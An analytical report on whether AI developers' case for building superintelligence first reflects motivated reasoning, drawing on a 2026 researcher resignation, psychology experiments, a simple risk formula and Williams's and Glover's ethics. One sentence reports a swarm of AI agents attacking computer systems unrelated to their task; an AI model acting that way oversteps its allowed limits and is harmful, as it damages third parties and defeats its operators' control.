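# Motivated reasoning and status incentives among AI developers who argue for building superintelligence first

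## What motivated reasoning is, and why people who fear AI build it

Some of the people who run the leading artificial intelligence companies, and many of their employees, say that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could kill everyone. These same people are trying to build it. A common reason they give is that somebody else would otherwise build it first and take less care. Psychologists have studied for decades how people come to believe what suits them, and this belief suits people who get salaries, shares and considerable status from the work. But a belief's convenience alone doesn't show whether it is true.

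On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why on X. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and both were "gambling with our lives". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He said that Anthropic's staff had, but were still "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

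Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly within a day. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend.) "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He stayed in his job. Ten months earlier, posting as evhub (2025), he had called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic.

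Two more Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account. Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate", Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, far more than earlier safety resignations had drawn. That reach is not evidence that he is right. Lichtenberg points to research on how repeated exposure alone can make a belief seem more plausible, an effect that applies equally to true and false warnings.

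Coxon's finances are better evidence, at least about his sincerity. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own their shares, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop*. That makes it hard to read his warning as a sales pitch for his old employer, though he still has a financial stake in the industry he criticises because he holds equity in OpenAI. In the same interview he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would force a company to cut corners in the future.

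The AI race is between the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, summarises Coxon's view that OpenAI and Anthropic care more about beating each other and their global competitors to the most advanced model than about safety. The part of the race that frightens people most is recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI models build better AI models with little human help. Money was also at stake. Nolan reports that when Coxon resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion.

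### How a wish gets into an argument

Someone playing the computer game *Civilization* at ten in the evening knows it is time for bed, but then thinks that this turn is not a very natural stopping point and that another half an hour won't matter much. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an online essay, uses this example to argue that such reasoning mainly serves to fool oneself, since nobody else is there to fool. The essay's theory of how the habit evolved is speculative. Its underlying observation, that a person can be sincere and still reason towards the answer he or she wants, is sound enough, and it matters for AI developers.

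The standard account of how this happens is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990). Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton, distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Both work by affecting which memories, beliefs and rules of inference come to mind. In the experiments Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others, and so had a reason to be accurate, thought harder and relied less on first impressions. People with a directional goal search their memory for anything that supports the conclusion they want, and sometimes combine what they find into a new theory. They don't notice that they would have recalled different things if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from two other psychologists, calls the result an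 "illusion of objectivity".

People come to believe what they want, Kunda writes, "only to the extent that reason permits". They need a justification that looks as if it would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't construct one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. In one experiment, Kunda and two colleagues selected extraverts and introverts, then led some of each to think that extraversion helps people succeed and others to think that introversion does. Both extraverts and introverts shifted their views of themselves towards the trait they had heard praised. But the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did, because what participants already knew about themselves limited the shift.

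Because of this limit, a researcher who fears AI but wants to keep working at a frontier developer cannot simply decide that all is well, and needs a respectable argument. One such argument is the build-first argument, which holds that a careful developer lowers the total risk by reaching the frontier, because others will build the technology anyway. We would expect intelligent people to find this argument respectable whether they were reasoning from a wish or the argument was good, which makes AI developers hard to judge.

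Thomas Gilovich, a psychologist at Cornell, described motivated reasoning as a shift in the standard of proof. When people like a claim, they ask in effect, "Can I believe this?", and the answer is usually yes because almost any claim has some support. When they dislike a claim, they ask, "Must I believe this?", and the answer is usually no because almost any body of evidence has a flaw. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) tested the idea in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, using a logic puzzle that most people get wrong.

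They had 44 Cornell students fill in a questionnaire that classified each of them as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable a person's feelings are. Then they gave the students a rule to check, for example that everyone low in lability in a certain study had died early. Four cards stood for four people in that study and showed "low lability", "high lability", "early death" and "late death", with the missing fact about each person on the back. The right cards to turn over are "low lability" and "late death", because only those two could reveal somebody who breaks the rule. People tend to overlook the "late death" card. When the rule implied an early death for their own type, 46% of the students solved the puzzle, compared with 10% when it concerned the other type.

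The study is small, but the students with a motive reasoned better, because they went looking for the counterexample. Motivated reasoning goes wrong when people take this kind of care with the conclusions they dislike but not with the ones they like. An AI researcher might ask "can I believe this?" about the idea that the company makes the world safer, and "must I believe this?" about the idea that the right thing is to resign. The researcher could answer both questions honestly and still reach the conclusion he or she wanted.

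Later work has complicated Kunda's account without overturning it. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), reports that selective memory, which is central to that account, has only a small and uneven effect across studies, and that the clearest cases of motivated reasoning come from how people evaluate evidence already in front of them. The review also discusses a proposal that the bias is driven by threats to a person's self-image, and that money matters mostly through its effect on self-image. This remains an open question, but if the proposal is right, a researcher's sense of being one of the responsible people may bias their reasoning more than the shares they own.

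Motivated reasoning also persists most easily where evidence is ambiguous and slow to arrive. A runner who overrates his talent finds out at the next race. There has not yet been a comparable test of whether careful developers make superintelligence safer, so a mistaken belief about it can last a long time, whether it came from a wish or an ordinary error.

In this report, motivated reasoning means the process of steering one's reasoning, usually without noticing, towards a conclusion one wants. A self-serving belief is the result of that process. It is sincerely held but tilted towards the holder's interest, which can be money but also standing, power or a good conscience.

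### Four explanations for warning and building at once

The simplest suspicion is that the warnings are a lie. Axios reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the companies already in the lead. Deliberate deception fits badly with Coxon's forfeited shares, and with his claim that executives voice their fears in private but tone them down for the press, since a hype campaign would need the opposite. Axios adds that its reporters had spoken for months with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked". This is much better evidence that the fear is real than that the stated reason for building is real, because someone could be truly afraid of AI and still give a false account of why they work on it.

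If the developers sincerely fear AI and sincerely believe that building it helps, that belief may still be self-serving, because they may have accepted it more easily than someone with nothing to gain would have. Coxon described something close to this when he told Axios that inside the company there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help to justify pressing on. This is one critic's impression after four months there, but the developers' views of their rivals are the right place to look for motivated reasoning, since the case for racing rivals gets stronger as they seem more dangerous.

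The developers may also have thought the matter through and would have come to the same view if they owned no shares. Hubinger's reply can easily be read this way, because he volunteered the facts least flattering to his employer. Someone with no ulterior motive can still be wrong about the danger or the remedy. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, about his 10% estimate, that personal probabilities for an event without precedent are not measurements, and that plenty of serious researchers put the figure far lower.

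Another explanation is the competitive trap, in which every company sees the danger but none can remove it by stopping alone. The Next Web interprets the whole exchange this way, arguing that a company that stops hands the lead to whoever worries least. The trap differs from honest judgement in what the people involved would prefer. Someone who accepts the build-first argument thinks their company's work makes things better, whereas someone in the trap may think it makes things worse but carry on because stopping would ruin the company and save nobody.

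Some people in the industry seem to see themselves this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of top AI firms signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development. Days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must slow their most powerful models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also argued for pacing. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, notes that the limits Amodei proposed depend on the whole industry acting together.

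A trap of this sort explains companies better than it explains individuals, since an employee can always do what Coxon did. Umoh describes the choice using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (staying and trying to change the institution from inside). "We can't stop alone" is also a belief about the world, and a company has obvious reasons to find it persuasive.

### One employee, four readings

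Hana, an invented researcher, tests new models for dangerous behaviour at a frontier developer. Her shares vest next year and could make her rich. In an interview she says there is perhaps one chance in ten that superintelligence leads to human extinction. The next morning she signs off the tests that let her company start training a stronger model. When a friend asks how she can do both, she answers that if her company stopped, a more reckless one would take the lead.

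Hana may be lying. In that case, she thinks her company is no more careful than its rivals, but she wants the shares, and she brings up reckless competitors because it makes the friend drop the subject. Or she may believe every word, after reading reports of rivals' carelessness with interest and criticism of her own employer only to find faults in it. Or she may have scrutinized both sides equally, asked colleagues who disagree to attack her reasoning, and concluded that her tests catch things a replacement would miss. Or she may think the whole enterprise is a mistake and support a treaty to halt it, but stay because there is no treaty and her resignation would barely delay the training run.

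She says and does the same things in all four versions. They differ in things an observer cannot see, such as what she tells herself or what she would conclude if the shares became worthless overnight. Real people can also fit several versions at once. A researcher may be right that no company can stop alone and still exaggerate how reckless the other companies are because it makes the job easier to live with.

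Psychologists face the same difficulty in the laboratory and call it observational equivalence. People very often already believe what they want to be true, so a biased-looking judgement could come from either the belief or the wish. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate the two. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some knowing its results and some not. Both prior beliefs and wishes affected the ratings. This does not fully separate them, because people may have formed the prior belief to suit the wish, or the wish to suit the belief. Hana's case is harder still to judge, because there is no questionnaire from before she joined the company. She may have taken the job because she already thought careful developers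 lower the risk, or she may have come to think so afterwards.

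## The argument for building first, premise by premise

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation", and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI with several others. The email became public years later in a court case between them.

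Those few lines contain most of the build-first argument. But Altman didn't explain why Google would do it worse, or consider whether a second serious project would make Google hurry. AI developers have since addressed both points in different ways.

### The argument in its holders' words

OpenAI's 2018 Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a lower bar than superintelligence. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". So it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

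Anyone who builds only because others would do it worse should be willing to make this promise, since their reason for building disappears once somebody at least as careful is ahead. But the promise was loose, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one of the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

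Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise in the newer statement, *Our principles*, and expects only "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the two documents and also found no mention of stepping aside in the new one. OpenAI's website still carried the old Charter, including the promise, in June 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the company considers itself bound by it.

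After leaving OpenAI, Musk founded xAI, though he had warned for years that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his explanation from June 2025. He said he had been "dragging my feet" until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Given the choice between being a spectator and a participant, he said, "I'd rather be a participant." Here Musk gives a prediction and a preference, but no reason for the preference. He gives one in the longer version in Rude Vulture's *I’ve been saying for years that we need to slow down AI*, where he says that a spectator can't influence the direction of AI and a participant can at least try.

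A month later, while presenting a new xAI model, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". His reason is curiosity, which would be just as strong if his taking part made things worse.

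*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives the company's short version of the argument. It calls Anthropic's position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei (2026) gives the fullest version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November. He argues that the risk depends on how people build AI and is not fixed, as it would be in a roll of "grim cosmic dice". In his view, a careful company can therefore make the total risk lower than if the company had never existed.

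Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its good practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match those practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. This is his own account, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way, but the mechanism is common in labour markets.

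Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, though critics attribute that plan to him. Yet his first reason for thinking a pause is "infeasible and undesirable" is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which describes a race in the ordinary sense, against governments. His other reasons are that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. He writes that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe it could not be built safely.

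Amodei doesn't specify what would change the company's mind. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, an online post, says developers should state publicly why they are building something they consider dangerous and name verifiable observations that would make them strongly consider stopping. The Charter's trigger, though loose, came closer to that standard than Amodei's assurance does.

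### What has to be true

Taken apart, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not this developer does.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it.
3. This developer would build it more safely than the others.
4. Influencing the outcome requires being at the frontier.
5. This developer's entry doesn't add more risk than it removes.

The claim that somebody will build superintelligence anyway doesn't specify when, and whether it is true depends partly on the people who make it. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman said in a September 2026 interview that a 10% risk of catastrophe was not acceptable. Asked why he didn't sit down with Amodei, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to work out a plan, Altman said, "I think that will happen". He had also told his staff that it was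 unclear whether every company would agree to slow down. Even so, if a handful of companies can slow frontier development together, they are partly predicting their own behaviour when they say "it will happen anyway".

Timing matters even if somebody is certain to build superintelligence eventually. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, a company that brings those levels forward by a year does serious harm, whoever gets there first. Amodei answers that extra time was less useful in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

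This is plausible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because it implies that time was much less valuable when Anthropic was catching up than it is now that Anthropic is among the leaders. Amodei does point to real changes in 2026. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, including those of the company Hugging Face.

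Developers mean at least two things when they say that it matters who builds superintelligence. Anthropic mostly means that a careless company is more likely to lose control of its AI. OpenAI also worries about power ending up with too few people, even if the AI does what it is told. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The two worries can call for opposite policies, because another competitor spreads power more widely but also gives the others another reason to hurry.

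Of the argument's premises, vanity is most likely to distort a developer's belief that it would be safer than its rivals. Whether the rivals are worse is an empirical question, but every developer can claim to be safer than the others, and they can't all be right.

On the need to be at the frontier, OpenAI asserted in its Charter that policy and safety advocacy alone would be "insufficient". Askell and Carlsmith argue that being there matters because commercial success pays for research on the most capable models and gives Anthropic more say over policy and industry norms. But in a footnote to his November essay, Amodei says that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the case for being first, but not the case for being close enough that others take notice.

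Amodei acknowledges the added risk. He says there is a "real tension", because a leading company can do more to improve how others behave, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic cares about more than money, but they can't show that its existence has lowered the total risk, because nobody has seen how the other companies would have behaved without it.

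### The sums

The premises fit into a simple comparison. Suppose a developer who cares only about the chance of catastrophe is deciding whether to enter the race.

Risk if it stays out = q × r_o

Risk if it enters = q′ × [w × r_s + (1 − w) × r_o + a]

The first line multiplies the chance that others build superintelligence by the chance that they cause a catastrophe. The second averages the risk of catastrophe over the cases where this developer leads and where someone else does, then adds the risk from the extra hurry. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works. The last column gives the value at which each number would change the verdict if the others stayed the same.

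| Quantity | Meaning | Illustrative value | Entering becomes better if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that somebody builds it if this developer stays out | 0.90 | above 0.933 |
| q′ | Chance that somebody builds it if this developer enters | 1.00 | below 0.964 |
| w | This developer's chance of leading | 0.40 | above 0.50 |
| r_o | Risk of catastrophe if others lead | 0.30 | above 0.333 |
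| r_s | Risk of catastrophe if this developer leads | 0.20 | below 0.175 |
| a | Risk added by hurry | 0.02 | below 0.01 |

Staying out gives a risk of 0.9 × 0.30, or 27%. Entering gives 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.02, or 28%. So the developer should stay out, even though it is a third less dangerous than its rivals and has a 40% chance of beating them.

Small changes in the developer's estimates reverse this result. If it thinks its own risk is 15% instead of 20%, entering comes to 26% and it should enter. It should also enter if it thinks the others are 95% likely to build superintelligence without it, because staying out then comes to 28.5% and entering to 28%.

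Rearranging the two lines shows why. Entering is better only when

q′ × w × (r_o − r_s) > q′ × a + (q′ − q) × r_o

The left side is the benefit, which depends on how likely the developer is to lead and how much safer it is than the other developers. The right side is the harm, which comes from hurrying and from the extra chance that superintelligence gets built at all. In the example, the benefit is 4 points and the harm is 5.

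If all three risks double, others have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, this developer has a 40% chance, and the hurry adds 4 points. The total risk is then 54% if the developer stays out and 56% if it enters. Staying out is still safer, because every term in the comparison has doubled. A developer can therefore publicly admit the full danger, with alarming numbers, and still be biased about what decides the comparison: how much safer it is than its rivals, how likely they are to succeed without it, and how much its presence speeds them up.

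We would also expect motivated reasoning to concentrate on this premise, because it needs a justification that is hard to refute. Outsiders argue constantly about how dangerous AI is, so it is hard for a researcher to dismiss the danger, but hardly anyone can check whether a company's own risk is 20% or 15%. Hubinger's public estimate of the danger, however candid, is therefore little evidence about whether Anthropic should exist.

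Some kinds of pessimism do change the answer. Suppose the problem is so hard that everyone's risk is 20 points higher, making it 50% for the others and 40% for this developer. Staying out then comes to 45% and entering to 48%, which weakens the case for entering. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence and r_s equals r_o, entering can't lower the risk, however likely the developer is to lead. This is roughly Yudkowsky and Soares's position. They disagree with Amodei more about whether care makes much difference than about whether AI is dangerous.

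*Making Sense of the Death Race* compares AI developers with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25%, and an engineer who accepted such odds for a bridge would lose their job. The comparison fairly shows how used to the risk the industry has become. But an engineer who refuses to build a dangerous bridge can usually expect that there will be no bridge, whereas the build-first argument assumes that superintelligence will be built even if one developer refuses. The comparison therefore refutes a developer who thinks a 10% risk is acceptable in itself, but it doesn't answer one who says 10% is terrible yet better than the 15% they would expect if they didn't build.

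Defenders can fairly object that the formula leaves out the race to the top, which is supposed to make the other companies safer too. If this developer's example lowers the others' risk from 30% to 28%, entering brings the risk to 26.8%, slightly below the risk of staying out. But its example might also provoke them into cutting corners, which would raise their risk instead. The formula also leaves out the benefits of AI, which Amodei regards as enormous. He writes in the September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Such benefits strengthen the case for building at some point, but they support building now only to the extent that waiting would lose them.

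Nobody knows these quantities to within a few percentage points. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, putting the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". An honest developer with that much uncertainty could decide for or against building first, and might not notice what led them to that decision.

### When somebody else really would do it

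Someone who uses the replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will", needn't claim to improve anything, unlike someone who makes the build-first argument. If the replacement would behave in exactly the same way, taking the job doesn't change the outcome, so a salary is enough reason to take it. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes an OpenAI researcher who reasons that the company will probably destroy the world with or without them, so they may as well be well paid, but it treats this explanation as overdone for most people. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory how the excuse affects behaviour, and philosophers have asked whether it is a good excuse when it's true.

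The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* relates that his health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the work will go on without George. The job would go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal, which is partly why the older man wants George to have it.

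This is very close to the build-first argument, and Williams stipulates that the claim about the replacement is true. The case is easy for a utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* says that on this view George should take the job, because the weapons will arrive more slowly and his children will be better off.

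Williams doubted this, objecting to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) describes the doctrine as making us responsible for what other people do. Williams's larger objection was about integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is, and the utilitarian expects him to drop it as soon as someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences.

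Consequentialists, who hold that only outcomes matter, reply that George's refusal preserves his integrity but does nothing for anyone the weapons kill sooner because of it. They may add that the work would make George miserable, or that his taking it would set a bad precedent, but a large enough benefit would outweigh these side effects. So if the claim about the replacement is true and the replacement is worse, a consequentialist should accept that taking part can be justified, and even required.

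I think this reply is strong for George but applies poorly to the founder of an AI company. George does good by working slowly in a job that already exists. A founder who wants influence at the frontier has to work fast, and the new company adds a competitor. Hurry is therefore negative for George in the formula but positive for the founder. A safety researcher who joins an existing company is more like George, and can reasonably ask whether the next candidate would catch fewer problems. Williams's objection applies less to Amodei, who wants AI to exist and has made it his life's work, than to an employee who thinks building it is a mistake.

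The British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) observed in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" that most people don't take the excuse very seriously, but that it is hard to refute if decisions should depend wholly or mainly on their consequences. He distinguished it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

To counter that claim, Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but together the thefts leave them all hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as its fraction of the whole. The same principle applies to an engineer who is one of thousands working on a model. It doesn't defeat the replacement excuse, though, because if another bandit would take the same beans, the villagers would be just as hungry if the first one stayed home.

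Glover also argued that people who refuse have an effect that is easy to overlook, because acts of moral independence weaken social pressure and make it easier for others to question the powerful. Coxon's resignation is a good example. Anthropic could presumably hire someone else to train its models, so his leaving may have had little effect on that work, but it also prompted colleagues to speak up in public.

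Even when the excuse is sound, letting people use it creates another problem. If everyone accepted it, people would use bad versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) takes this problem from Glover's paper, along with one proposed solution, which is to let only a few people know that the excuse is ever valid. AI developers have done the opposite and published theirs. Secrecy would hardly help anyway, because most of the few people who understand the technology well enough to judge the claim would get rich from building it.

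The excuse also does not answer a complaint about fairness. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) notes that someone who objects to unfairness thinks it bad whether or not it burdens anyone. A developer who takes a large reward for work that endangers everyone else, without asking them, may be treating them unfairly even if a rival would have exposed them to the same danger.

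## Experiments on self-serving belief

The build-first argument can depend on a few percentage points that nobody can measure, so even a slight bias in a developer's estimates could decide it. To find out whether money had biased Hana, the invented researcher with shares in her company, someone would have to run her career twice, once with the shares and once without. Experimenters can approximate this by randomly choosing which people get a stake in a conclusion, so that those with and without a stake start with similar beliefs on average. If the two groups' beliefs then diverge, the stake is the likely cause.

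### From a wish to a belief

Suppose Hana wonders whether her company makes the world safer. She recalls dangerous behaviour that her team caught before a model's release, but doesn't look for what they missed. People often search selectively like this, even when the missing information is free and matters a lot to them. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2016) point out in their review *Mindful Economics* that many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free and accurate test for it. Investors, too, look up the value of their portfolios much more often on days when the market is up.

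Some unwelcome evidence reaches Hana anyway, and she examines it more harshly than she would examine praise. In two experiments that Bénabou and Tirole describe, participants took an IQ test and estimated their chances of ranking in each tenth of the group. The experimenters then told them whether they had ranked above or below a randomly chosen participant, and asked for new estimates. Because the experimenters knew each person's starting belief, they could calculate how far the news should have shifted it under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. People adjusted their beliefs by roughly the right amount after good news but by too little after bad news. Those who ended up with a low opinion of their score would pay to avoid learning their true rank. This asymmetry doesn't always appear, though. Alexander Coutts (2019) found no difference between how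 people handled good or bad news and how they handled neutral information.

Hana also has to decide what counts as safe. Her company does well compared with its most careless rival and terribly compared with the standards for bridges. Both comparisons are defensible, so she can pick the convenient one without feeling that she has cheated. Negotiators do something similar with pay. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where each side tended to compare local salaries with those in districts that suited its case. The study was not an experiment, and some of the negotiators may have been bluffing.

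Finally, Hana stops looking once she has an answer she finds acceptable. If half of all reports on her question favour her company, and she reads until she finds a favourable one or has read three, she will finish on a favourable report seven times out of eight. She could judge each report fairly and still end up with a biased view, because she keeps reading only after an unfavourable one.

### What it costs to be wrong

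Wishful beliefs are limited by what people can justify to themselves, as Kunda argued, and by the consequences of being wrong. Bénabou and Tirole treat belief as a trade-off, usually an unconscious one, between accuracy and desirability. In their model, a person receives good or bad news and may misremember bad news as good. The person then acts on that belief, and only later learns the truth and suffers for any mistake.

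A simpler version keeps the trade-off and leaves out the timing. Let p be the probability that the evidence supports, and b the probability that the person comes to believe. The belief brings a benefit of s × b, where s measures how much the person gains from holding it. Departing from the evidence costs c × (b − p)² / 2, so large departures cost disproportionately more than small ones. The net benefit is

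s × b − c × (b − p)² / 2

This is greatest at the point where moving any further from the evidence would cost as much as it gained, which is where s = c × (b − p). So the person ends up believing

b = p + s / c

Suppose the evidence gives a 40% chance that Hana's company lowers the total risk (p = 0.4). If s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, she will believe the chance is 60%. That belief gives her a benefit of 0.06 and a loss of 0.01, for a net benefit of 0.05. Sticking to the evidence would have given her 0.04.

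Late or absent feedback makes c small, because people seldom suffer for a mistake that nobody discovers. Suppose an error about superintelligence has a 50% chance of being discovered while Hana can still face consequences for it. Then c halves to 0.25, and her belief rises to 80%. If the chance is one in three, her belief reaches 100%.

c is small even though Hana thinks superintelligence could kill her, because c measures what she loses by holding the wrong belief, and her belief hardly affects whether anyone builds superintelligence. Economists often use the example of voters, who lose very little by holding a mistaken opinion because one vote almost never decides an election. (Bénabou and Tirole add that political opinions also affect how people see themselves and how others see them, so people can lose a lot by holding them after all.) The more likely it is that someone else would do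 Hana's job, the less she loses by being wrong about whether anybody should do it. A chief executive's beliefs have much more effect on what happens, which ought to make executives more careful than their staff, but executives also gain more from a convenient belief.

A stake can also bias people towards pessimism, in which case s is negative. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of successful students and athletes who tell themselves their past exams or competitions were easy so that they will keep working. A critic whose reputation depends on AI being dangerous has a motive to overrate the danger.

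The model is a way of organising the evidence, and nobody has measured s or c for an AI developer. But it makes two testable predictions. People's beliefs should lean towards their own interests, and they should lean less when errors have worse consequences. Experiments support the first prediction much more strongly than the second.

### Taking a side by lot

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues, reports the classic experiment on the first prediction. They gave pairs of participants the same file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident and randomly assigned one to act for the plaintiff and the other for the defendant. Each pair then bargained over a settlement, and delay cost them money. Participants also predicted, privately and for a reward, what outsiders would think fair and how the judge had ruled.

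Pairs who learned their roles before reading the file made widely different predictions, and their negotiations often dragged on or broke down. Pairs who read the file first disagreed much less. Everyone had the same facts and the same reason to predict the judge's decision accurately, so the bias must have entered largely during reading. An earlier bargaining experiment in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) fits this account. Bénabou and Tirole report that its negotiators later recalled more facts that favoured their own side.

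The lawsuit result has been replicated, though with smaller effects. In the original experiment, which had a sample of 94, learning the role first had very large effects, widening the disagreement by 1.09 standard deviations for fairness and 0.93 for the judge's ruling. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and found effects of 0.65 and 0.39.

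If the order matters this much, it also matters whether AI researchers first think hard about whether their company should exist before or after they take a job there. Those who read the arguments only after taking the job resemble the participants who already knew their side when they read the file, unlike researchers who had studied the question for years before anyone offered them a job.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions. Organisers assign teams at random to argue for or against a motion, and debaters get 15 minutes to prepare. The economists surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries just before they began speaking. They asked how likely certain factual claims were to be true, each of which would help one side. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement,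 they asked whether more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey had thought that Europe's passport-free zone did their country more harm than good. They also asked whether teams on a given side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, so that debaters' confidence in their own skill would not affect the answer. Accurate answers raised their chance of winning a cash prize.

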